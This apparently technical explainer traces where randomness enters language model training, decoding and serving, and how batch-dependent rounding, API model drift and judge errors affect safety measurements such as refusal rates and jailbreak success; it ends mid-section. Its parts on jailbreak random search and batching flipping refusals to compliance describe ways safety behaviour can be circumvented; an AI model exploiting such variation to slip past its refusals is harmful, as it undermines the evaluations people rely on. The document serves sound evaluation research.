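# Where randomness enters a language model pipeline, and which safety results depend on it

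## Which steps of a language model pipeline are random?

A large language model continues text by scoring every possible next piece of text, adding one, and repeating. Developers train most of these models to decline harmful requests. To check the result, a tester sends the model a set of harmful requests, labels each response as a refusal or as compliance, and reports the refusal rate, which is the share of requests the model declined. If the tester repeats the test, the refusal rate may change. Even if it stays the same, the model may have declined a different set of requests.

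Only some steps of a language model pipeline are random. Some steps compute the same function every time. Others draw numbers from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting number called the seed. Still others vary with conditions that no seed controls, such as how many other people are using the server at that moment. A tester has to know which steps are which, because setting a seed makes the pseudo-random draws repeatable but doesn't remove the variation caused by server conditions.

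### Training

A model's weights are numbers that a generator first sets to random values, called the initialisation. The training text is also shuffled at random. Pretraining then adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. *PolyPythias* (2025) is a suite of fifty pretraining runs with models of 14 to 410 million weights, or parameters. Each run uses one seed to set both the initialisation and the data order.

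*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports an experiment that separates the effects of initialisation and data order. The experiment used three groups of five 300-million-parameter models, varying the random seeds for both in the first group, only for initialisation in the second, and only for data order in the third. The final loss, a measure of prediction error, had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only initialisation varied, and 0.0072 when only data order varied. If the two contributed independently, varying both should give about 0.0105. Five models per group is few, but the pattern fits the paper's interpretation that a small disturbance is enough to cause most of the variation, and the source of the disturbance seems to matter little.

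Post-training is a shorter stage that comes next and teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. It has its own seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studies many small models given the same safety training, where the post-training seed sets only the order of the examples. The set of weights saved at the end is called a checkpoint.

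On ordinary hardware, training twice from the same seed does not produce the same checkpoint. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that some released models, which were meant to differ from the open model Pythia-160M in their initialisation, in fact shared both its initialisation and its data order. By the end of training, their weights were still about as far from the original's as those of models that had seen the data in another order. Chang and colleagues also got a different model when they repeated a pretraining run from its own seed, with bit-identical starting weights. Even with the seed fixed, the arithmetic on GPUs, the chips that do the training, can vary slightly from run to run, so training has both seeded and unseeded randomness.

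### From prompt to scores

Once the checkpoint exists, testing begins with a prompt. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the example "ChatGPT is great!", which becomes six tokens because the name takes three. For a given model, this step is a fixed computation, because the tokeniser uses one standard segmentation by default, even though the same string could be cut in other ways. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) had to sample the alternatives on purpose for its experiments.

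Next comes the forward pass, the computation that turns the tokens into a score for every possible next token, with the weights fixed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently across runs, write out its last step. The model's layers have by then condensed the text so far into a vector *h*. Each candidate token *i* has a learned vector *w* and a learned offset *b*, and its score is

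$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

These raw scores are the logits. A standard forward pass draws no random numbers. During training, some models use dropout, which zeroes internal values at random, but the software normally switches it off when the model answers prompts. Mathematically, the forward pass is a function, so the same input gives the same output.

Some safety tests use only the forward pass, not the response. For example, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to detect a property such as deception from the model's internal activations, the numbers computed during the forward pass. Running a probe on a fixed text involves no token sampling, though training the probe may use a random seed.

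### Choosing a token

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*T* is the temperature, a setting that sharpens the probabilities when it is low and flattens them when it is high. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with logits 2.0 and 1.8. Dividing the numerator and denominator by the first token's exponential gives its probability as 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2/*T*)), which depends only on the gap between the logits. At temperature 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.819), or 0.55. At temperature 0.5, the gap doubles to 0.4 and the probability rises to 1 / (1 + 0.670), or 0.60. The effect is larger when the gap is wider. In Hydari and Iqbal's example with four tokens, the leading token's probability is 0.45 at temperature 2, 0.64 at temperature 1 and 0.87 at temperature 0.5.

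Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token. In the two-token example, it picks the first token every time, whether the odds are 55 to 45 or 99 to 1. People also call this temperature zero, and software usually treats that setting as a special case because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. Greedy decoding is a fixed computation, but testers cannot always use it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list temperature among the settings that can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

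Otherwise the software samples a token. It divides the range from 0 to 1 among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities, draws a number in that range from the pseudo-random generator, and picks the token whose portion contains the number. At temperature 1, the first token covers 0 to 0.55 and the second covers the rest, so a draw of 0.57 picks the second token. At temperature 0.5, the same draw picks the first token, because its portion now extends to 0.60. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the forward pass again on the longer text, so one early difference can change the rest of the response.

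A fixed seed makes sampling repeatable, as Hydari and Iqbal show by induction. If two copies of a model have the same text, logits and generator state, they draw the same number and pick the same token, so they begin the next step with the same text and generator state, and so on to the end. Repeatability is useful for debugging, but a repeated result is weak evidence about safety. If the first token in the example opens a refusal and the second opens a compliant answer, a tester whose seed produces 0.57 will see compliance in all of a hundred runs, while one whose seed produces 0.30 will see a hundred refusals. Each has measured only one draw, and would need many different seeds to find that the model refuses 55% of the time.

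### Running the model on a real server

The forward pass does not depend on the seed, but its computed result can depend on the conditions under which it runs. Computers round numbers as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. Horace He and collaborators made this argument in a 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. Willison (2025) quotes their central claim that nearly all language model services give varying answers to the same prompt mainly because the batch size varies with the load on the server. This applies to other kinds of chip as well as to GPUs.

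Rounding can change the sampled token even when the seed and prompt stay the same. In the two-token example, if rounding raises the second logit from 1.80 to 1.81 (exaggerated here to keep the digits visible), the first token's probability drops from 0.550 to 0.547. A draw of 0.549 then selects the second token instead of the first. Fu, Qi and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 move noticeably under such variation while those near 0 or 1 move much less, so the output is most exposed where no token was close to certain. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) demonstrates that greedy decoding doesn't fully prevent this either, because rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores highest.

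Companies that sell access to models through an API (an interface that other programs call) therefore promise only limited reproducibility. OpenAI offers a seed setting for "(mostly) deterministic" outputs, along with a fingerprint that identifies the configuration of its servers. Microsoft warns that responses can still vary when the seed and fingerprint both match. OpenAI (2023) attributed the remaining differences to "the inherent non-determinism of our models", but if He's explanation is correct, they come from the servers.

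Behind an API, the checkpoint itself may also change. Cohere warns that model updates may invalidate a seed. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it serves it, for example by adding a new safety filter. In product drift, the same name points to a different model, as when Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash in October 2026. Facchini asked one dated version of GPT-4.1 to judge startup pitches in September 2025 and again a year later, with byte-identical prompts and 5,400 calls each time. The model's preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and was 0.38 in a third round five weeks later. The 2025 responses include no record of which model answered, so the cause is unknown. But the last two rounds agree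 much more closely than the first two, as one would expect if the provider had changed something between the first two.

Such comparisons need a baseline, because even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. Earlier work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed their answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when the same version was asked twice, as summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Tracking token probabilities avoids some of that noise. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used this method to detect changes in models whose names stayed the same at several providers, including one change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure and three in a DeepSeek model on Fireworks, all within six months.

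### Judging and averaging

The judge that then labels each response may be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or another language model. A phrase list gives the same response the same label every time, but that label can be wrong. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports a manual review of 63 cases in which automated scoring had suggested a changed verdict. Only 17 were real changes in behaviour, and many of the others were refusals in different words.

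Using a language model as a judge adds a second set of sources of randomness, from the judge's own sampling, batching and provider. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), a GPT-4o evaluator produced a clear effect in eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero effect in eight runs in June, under the same dated model name. The paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation. That seems too confident, since a broken parser would also produce eight exact zeros.

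Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the safety training, may add another source of randomness to the test. Some testers use a fixed list of attacks, while others run a program that tries random rewordings until one works, and that search also has a seed. The final step, averaging the labels into a score, is not random.

| Stage | Fixed computation | Seeded randomness | Unseeded variation |
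|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | the rule for updating weights | initialisation, data order | rounding on the training GPUs |
| Post-training | the rule for updating weights | order of the examples | rounding on the training GPUs |
| Tokenising | standard segmentation | none by default | a new tokeniser after a model change |
| Forward pass | the mathematical function | none | batch size, GPU type and count, choice of kernel (the small GPU program for one operation) |
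| Choosing a token | greedy choice | sampling | logits that moved in the forward pass |
| Attack | a fixed list of prompts | random search | changes in the model under attack |
| Access through an API | none guaranteed | the seed setting, where there is one | changed serving, changed model version |
| Judging | a phrase list | a judge that samples its verdict | a judge model's batches and version changes |
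| Averaging | the mean | a random choice of prompts | none |

Hydari and Iqbal instead classify variation by where it enters a system in use. Their typology has six layers: token sampling; model computation and serving; the construction of the context, such as retrieved documents; the parsing of the output into an action; the response of tools and the outside world; and the effect on the process the system serves. The later layers matter mostly for agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. Fixing a seed controls only the sampling layer, so a web page the agent reads can still change between runs. Hydari and Iqbal also distinguish the source of a difference from the place where it appears. This is useful when studying refusals, because a changed verdict looks the same whether token sampling, batching or the judge caused it.

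### Four kinds of claim

How much the variation in the table weakens a safety result depends on what the result claims. "The model refuses this prompt" is a claim about one prompt, and every source of variation in the table can change whether it holds. A single response is weak evidence for it unless the probability of refusal was far from 50%.

"The model refuses 90% of these prompts" describes an average, which varies less than the individual results because changes in opposite directions cancel. The average can stay the same even when many results change. For example, two runs over 100 prompts can both end at 90 refusals while the ten failures in one run are all on different prompts from the ten in the other, so 20 prompts changed verdict. Averaging does not cancel the errors of a judge that errs mostly in one direction.

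A broader claim is that a particular checkpoint resists jailbreaks regardless of the seed or the server running it. To support this claim, a tester has to vary the seeds and the serving conditions. If the model is behind an API, the tester also needs some reason to think the checkpoint hasn't changed.

A claim that models trained on certain data with certain safety training resist jailbreaks is about a training recipe, so a single checkpoint is a sample of one. Chang and colleagues measured the risk of relying on one checkpoint, using 1-billion-parameter models. For each of 25 pretraining data sets, they used three pretraining runs and two post-trained models from each run. They then compared the data sets in pairs to see which one produced models that were jailbroken more often. When a single model represented each data set, 23.4% of comparisons came out in the opposite order from the averages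 over all six models. Collecting more responses from the same two models would not remove the part of this error that comes from differences between training runs.

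## Why can the same prompt get different answers at temperature zero?

At temperature zero, the same prompt should in theory produce the same text every time. Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He's post setting out the batch-size explanation. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

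Greedy decoding draws no random numbers, so fixing a seed could not have prevented this. The differences start with rounding.

### Rounding makes addition depend on order

Floating-point arithmetic, the rounded kind that computers use, is not associative, which means that grouping the same numbers differently can change their sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, rounds after every addition, and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, each 4 disappears when 1004 is rounded to 1000, so the total stays at 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair again gives 1000 but the second gives 8, and the combined 1008 rounds to 1010. In exact arithmetic, the total is 1012 regardless of the grouping.

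Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only seven binary digits after the leading one. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 (1/128) apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is less than half the gap. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23 binary digits, and there both orders give the same total. FP32 makes rounding errors smaller but doesn't eliminate them, so adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in different orders still changes the last digits.

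### The sums inside a forward pass

Three operations in the forward pass add up long lists of numbers. Normalisation rescales each token's vector by its size, which requires summing the squares of its entries. Matrix multiplication produces each output number by adding thousands of products, and the formula for a logit, *w* · *h* + *b*, contains one such sum. Attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, contains two matrix multiplications and also sums over those tokens.

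Pointwise operations, such as applying the same function to every entry of a vector, have no long sum to reorder, because each output entry depends on the inputs at only one position. Running a model on several GPUs adds another sum, because each GPU computes part of a result and the system then adds the parts.

A GPU has many cores that work in parallel, and a kernel divides each sum among them in whatever way is fastest, which depends on how much other work there is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two cores and a row of four numbers. If the row is alone in the batch, the kernel splits it so that neither core is idle. One core adds the first pair, the other adds the second pair, and the GPU combines the results. If the batch contains four rows, each core can add whole rows from left to right. On the three-digit computer, the row 1000, 4, 4, 4 would sum to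 1010 when it is alone and to 1000 when it is in a batch of four.

Real software makes many such choices. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traced several of them in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models. In a common attention kernel, the number of pieces a sum is split into depends on the batch. The step that combines results from several GPUs switches algorithms depending on how many bytes the batch sends.

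The order can also depend on how the server splits up the request. Servers process a prompt's tokens together, then generate the response one token at a time, and they often store intermediate results to reuse if another request starts with the same text. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles stored and new tokens separately. If 80 tokens are stored and 48 are new, the kernel needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones. If nothing is stored, the same 128 tokens fill exactly four blocks. This difference in grouping can change the rounding even though the text is the same.

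### Threads finishing in random order, or a changing batch?

An older explanation is that parallelism itself causes the differences. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and if each thread adds its result to a running total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition varies from run to run. Yuan and colleagues describe the order as "determined by thread scheduling", and Thinking Machines quotes that passage in its post to dispute the explanation.

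As its main counterexample, the lab multiplied the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got bit-identical results every time, despite the parallel threads and the rounding. Some kernels add results in the order they arrive, but a typical forward pass contains none, because other methods are about as fast. Batch size did change the result. Multiplying one row of a matrix alone gave different numbers from multiplying it together with 2,047 other rows, and rerunning the script reproduces both answers. So the server would give the same outputs if it received exactly the same requests at the same times. A user cannot arrange that, because the other requests come from other people.

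When the lab replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions of the Feynman prompt were identical. This result alone doesn't rule out the older explanation, a race between threads, because the new kernels would also have removed any such race. The repeated multiplication is better evidence against it.

Later measurements mostly fit the batch explanation. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) reran the same prompts with the same software and found that the output changed for only 0.86% of them. Verma did not trace the cause of these changes, which might come from small differences in how the engine grouped the requests. Thread order can still matter with particular kernels. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues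 (2026) point out that one classic way of splitting a matrix multiplication adds its partial sums in the order they arrive. The same problem is more common in training, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open model.

### From a rounding error to a different text

A rounding error changes the top token only if it shifts the logits by more than the gap between the two highest. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which two runs of a model produced identical text until they reached a near-tie between two words. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead.

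The gap in the first run corresponds to a logit difference of 0.125, which is the spacing between neighbouring BF16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32, where logits can easily fall. In the second run the two words are practically tied, so a single rounding step in one of the logits may explain the whole reversal.

Cooper and colleagues measured how often a model comes this close to a tie by recording the gap at 2.6 million token positions for three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, so at a typical position the top token was at least 50 times as likely as the runner-up. But about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 had one below 0.001. Moving a model running in BF16 from one type of GPU to another shifted the gap by a median of 0.063.

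These two measurements are enough for a rough estimate of how often texts diverge. For small gaps, the share of positions with a gap below *x* is about *ρx*, where *ρ* was between 0.06 and 0.17. A shift of size *Δ* can change the top token only where the gap is smaller than *Δ*, and only if the shift favours the runner-up, which happens about half the time. The chance *p* of a change at one token, and the chance that two responses of *L* tokens differ somewhere, are therefore

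$$p \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\Delta, \qquad P(\text{texts differ}) = 1-(1-p)^L$$

With *ρ* = 0.1 and *Δ* = 0.063, *p* is about 0.003, or one token in 320. Two responses of 300 tokens would differ 61% of the time, and two of 3,000 tokens would almost always differ. Cooper and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation, using the whole distribution of shifts, and compared its predictions with the divergence they observed. The median ratio of predicted to observed divergence was 1.5, which is good for such a simple model, since the observed rates ranged from 0.08% to 100%.

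Fu and colleagues also explain why probabilities near 0 or 1 barely move. They ran each setting 50 times on four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and found that logits vary by similar amounts whether a token is likely or unlikely. The softmax then removes most of this variation when the probability is near 0 or 1. With two candidate tokens, a small change in the logit gap changes the probability by about *p*(1 − *p*) times as much, where *p* is now the token's probability. A shift of 0.063 in the gap moves a probability of 50% by about 1.6 percentage points, but one of 99% by only 0.06 points. The amount of noise was similar on three Nvidia GPUs and on Huawei's Ascend 910. It was also similar across versions of Google's Gemma 3 model from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, so using a larger model doesn't seem to reduce the noise, at least within this range.

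It is less clear whether large or small batches are noisier. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches when they ran each prompt on one GPU alongside other randomly chosen prompts. Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller batches, but they measured the effect of changing the number of GPUs at each batch size.

Once one token differs, the rest of the two responses usually differs too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 chat requests through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one at a time, then again on a server receiving six requests per second. For most requests, the two responses matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but for almost none between the first difference and the second. The Feynman prompt likewise had only two continuations at token 103 but produced 80 texts, because the responses kept splitting afterwards.

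### How much texts and scores change

The text of a response can change without changing the final answer. Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school-level maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark on a standard SGLang server at three levels of load, always with greedy decoding. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16. Each model's accuracy stayed within about 0.3 percentage points across the load levels because gains and losses in correct answers mostly cancelled out.

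Scores can vary much more on a small benchmark with long responses. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al.) tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, with greedy decoding. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

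| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The figure of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems, since each AIME'24 problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500 the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one point, although more than 90% of its responses diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The first two models in the table are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Their responses therefore have more tokens at which a change can happen, and Yuan and colleagues also found that these models' two most likely tokens were often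 nearly tied.

Changing the software can have a similar effect to changing the hardware. When Verma changed only vLLM's attention kernel library, the text changed on 55% of GSM8K prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, 39% for a Llama model and 43% for a Mistral model. Verma also cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which one reasoning model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 percentage points across five serving engines, and the jailbreak success rate on identical weights varied by 8.9 points. Some of that variation came from different default settings rather than rounding.

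Differences in the prompt are easy to mistake for numerical noise. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt format of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When they ran the test on one GPU before midnight and on another after it, the prompts contained different dates. This alone made up to 37.6% of the responses differ. Before attributing a difference to the GPU, a tester should check that the inputs were byte-identical.

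### What mixture-of-experts models add

Many large models, including Qwen3-235B, are mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. If two experts nearly tie for the last available slot, a rounding error could swap one for the other. The token would then pass through different weights, which could change the logits far more than the rounding error itself did.

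The evidence that this happens often is weak. Verma ran one prompt in five batch settings, including alone, among 31 copies of itself, and among 127 other prompts, and repeated the experiment five times. The mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-20b produced an average of 3.8 different texts. Another mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, produced two, as did the ordinary model Qwen3-14B, while Qwen3-8B produced one. An earlier single run had shown a larger difference, four texts against two, but this did not replicate. Verma did not record which experts the router chose, so the router's role remains a guess.

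Xin and colleagues found that load changed more texts for the mixture-of-experts model than for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, as described above. But the mixture-of-experts model failed fewer checks of whether the first 16 token probabilities stayed bit-identical when conditions such as the neighbouring requests changed. On SGLang, it failed 5 of 26 checks and Llama failed 9. On vLLM, it failed 2 of 23 and Llama failed 19 of 24. Perhaps rounding differences are rarer in this mixture-of-experts model but have larger effects when they occur. The two models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the router's effect.

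### Making results independent of the batch

The most direct remedy is batch-invariant kernels. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab compiled one configuration and used it for every batch size. For attention, it split each sequence into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces. A sequence of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. A standard kernel might split the same sequence into four pieces of 250 in one batch and two pieces of 500 in another.

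This method is slower because no single arrangement is fastest for every batch. In the lab's test, a server running an 8-billion-parameter model handled 1,000 requests in 26 seconds with standard kernels and 42 seconds with batch-invariant ones. SGLang soon adopted the method. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post by LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, reports an average slowdown of 34%. In LMSYS's tests, the standard mode produced up to 18 different texts in 50 trials, while the deterministic mode produced only one in every test. At the time, the deterministic mode did not support mixture-of-experts models.

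Newer measurements show much larger slowdowns for large models. Xin and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four GPUs. Compared with the standard settings, SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per output token, depending on the load, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. The largest slowdowns occurred on overloaded servers, because requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could handle them and the queue kept growing. On one GPU with an 8-billion-parameter model, SGLang's deterministic mode increased response time by 39 to 49%, close to the 2025 figure.

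Support for batch invariance has widened since 2025. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation lists the feature as in beta, though its developers have checked it on dozens of models, including mixture-of-experts models as large as DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-V4* describes batch-invariant kernels for training and use, with "minimal performance overhead". A laboratory that writes kernels for its own model can probably avoid much of the overhead of general-purpose software.

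Xin and colleagues offer a lower-overhead method for general-purpose engines. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once their settings are fixed, and that the batch affects the result only through the engine's choice of kernel and settings. Their system, Detent, finds the few values through which the batch affects that choice and holds them constant. When they tuned it for the expected load, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings. With settings tuned for a different kind of traffic, it could take four times as long as with settings tuned for the actual traffic.

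Another approach keeps the standard kernels but gives every batch the same shape. Most kernels treat all positions in a batch alike, so a request gets the same result whenever the batch has the same shape. Zhao and colleagues therefore process each prompt alone, then generate responses in batches padded to a fixed size with dummy entries. On a large Qwen model, one generation step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with this method. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that a similar method increased delay by only 5.4 to 6.9% with batches of four, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled it.

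### Checking tokens after generating them

All of these methods slow down every request, including those that don't need to be repeatable. LLM-42, a system by Gond and colleagues, instead generates text with the fast kernels and corrects it afterwards. It produces a few dozen tokens, then recomputes them all in a single pass of fixed shape, so the rounding in that pass is always the same. If all the tokens match, it releases them. Otherwise, it keeps the text before the first mismatch, substitutes the recomputed token, discards the rest and continues from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the check, because the original results can contain rounding differences even where the tokens match.

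This works because changes are rare and checking many tokens at once is much more efficient than generating them one by one. When every request had to be repeatable, LLM-42 redid at most 11% of tokens, and usually far fewer. Its advantage is clearest when few requests have to be repeatable. With 11 requests on one server, one of which had to be repeatable, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 for standard SGLang and 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode. But under heavy use, when all requests had to be repeatable, Xin and colleagues found that their own version of LLM-42 had a median response time four to five times as long as Detent's. They are competitors, but they checked that their version performed within 1.1% of the original in a comparable setting.

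### Matching results across different GPUs

None of the methods described so far guarantees the same text on another type of GPU. Two laboratories using different GPU types could both run batch-invariant kernels and get repeatable results, but their results could still differ from each other. Different GPUs run different kernels, and their matrix circuits round differently in ways the manufacturer does not document. Cooper and colleagues found that 31 to 100% of greedy responses in BF16 differed between at least two of three Nvidia GPU types, depending on the model and the benchmark.

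Running everything in FP32 removes nearly all of these differences, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles both memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of responses diverged across their configurations.

LayerCast reduces rounding errors but doesn't fix the order of the sums, so when two tokens are nearly tied, either can still be chosen. Cooper and colleagues found that it cut the typical shift between two GPU types from 0.063 to about 0.00002. By the formula above, the chance that two 300-token responses differ then falls from 61% to about 0.03%. The share of near ties shrinks only in proportion to the shift, so no finite precision makes this chance exactly zero. Cooper and colleagues still found differences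 in 5 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, affecting up to 0.51% of problems.

Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, makes the order of each sum depend only on the dimensions of the matrices. Instead of the specialised matrix circuits, it uses a basic multiply-and-add instruction whose rounding follows a published standard on every GPU. The matrix multiplications were bit-identical on all three GPU types, and the system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. One response in the whole test still differed between GPUs. They traced this to the attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not control, in a case where two tokens were exactly tied. The tests used single GPUs and small models, so they don't show whether the method works for models that need several GPUs.

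| Remedy | Reported cost | Same text in any batch? | Same text on other GPU types? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% slower on average (LMSYS); 1.59 to 6.34 times the time per token (Xin and colleagues) | yes | no |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 2.83 to 10.3 times the time per token (Xin and colleagues) | yes | no |
| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the time per token | yes | no |
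| Batches of fixed shape | 5.4 to 6.9% more delay (*BlockLock*) | yes | no |
| LLM-42 | about 2% fewer tokens per second if one request in 11 needs it | yes, for chosen requests | no |
| LayerCast | slower than BF16; 34% less memory than FP32 | nearly always | nearly always |
| ReproFuse | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast | yes, in the tests | all but one response in the tests |

Making answers repeatable does not make them more accurate. Batch-invariant kernels round as much as ordinary kernels do, but they round the same way every time. On GSM8K, the accuracy of SGLang's deterministic mode was within half a percentage point of the standard mode's. When two tokens nearly tie, the fixed order of operations determines which one is chosen, and another equally valid order might have produced the other.

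Above temperature zero, repeatable responses also require random draws that don't depend on the batch. LMSYS gave each request its own seed and computed the random numbers directly from it. But Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded responses still changed in all 20 of their tests in which one other request in the batch used greedy decoding or a different sampling method. The responses stayed the same when every request in the batch used ordinary temperature sampling.

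All these fixes require control of the server. A tester who can only access a model through an API cannot install a kernel or choose the batch, so they have to treat the remaining variation as part of the measurement.

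## Can batching alone turn a refusal into compliance?

Batching alone can turn a refusal into compliance, but it rarely does so in the models tested so far. The batch can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, and a single early token can determine whether a response begins with "I can't" or "Sure". The most direct evidence comes from Kadadekar's batching paper, which combines four studies. The concern is that ordinary server traffic could make a model comply with a prompt it would otherwise narrowly refuse, and none of the studies involves an attacker.

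### The paired test

Kadadekar ran each prompt under two or more serving conditions, such as alone and in a batch of eight, with the same weights and greedy decoding. A prompt flips if its label changes between two conditions. Because the test compares each prompt with itself, differences in difficulty between prompts can't cause a flip.

If batching changed 1% of all answers at random, it would also change about 1% of refusals, so flips on safety prompts alone don't show that batching affects safety in particular. The studies therefore include capability questions as controls, taken from two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU and ARC-Challenge) and from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The safety prompts come from AdvBench (a standard set of harmful requests), a set of jailbreak-style prompts, and BBQ (a test of social bias). Because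 of BBQ, the safety figures include some changed answers about bias as well as changed refusals.

### Study A: three small models

Study A covered 31,410 scored responses from three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, in batches of up to 32. Each row in its data is one prompt under the conditions being compared. Labels changed on 0.51% of safety rows and 0.14% of capability rows. A smaller replication on an enriched selection of prompts gave higher rates, 1.68% and 0.42%, but a similar ratio of safety to capability changes.

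Most of the apparent flips were scoring errors. The hand review left 17 real changes out of 63 candidates, and Kadadekar put the corrected rate at about 0.16%, or one in 600. At that rate, about one verdict would change across the 520 prompts of AdvBench.

The correction may also remove the gap between the safety and capability flip rates. Many of the false flips were refusals in different words, an error that can't occur with multiple-choice answers. If only 17 in 63 of the safety flips were real, the safety rate would fall from 0.51% to 0.14%, the same as the capability rate. This calculation is rough because a single reviewer checked the rows and some of the 63 may have been capability questions.

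In most of Study A, the requests were sent at the same time and the server grouped them itself. To check that batching was responsible, Kadadekar also submitted prompts as a single list, which forces the server to process them together. Safety labels flipped in 0.80% of these cases, and the results matched those from the first method 99.4% of the time.

### Study B: fifteen models

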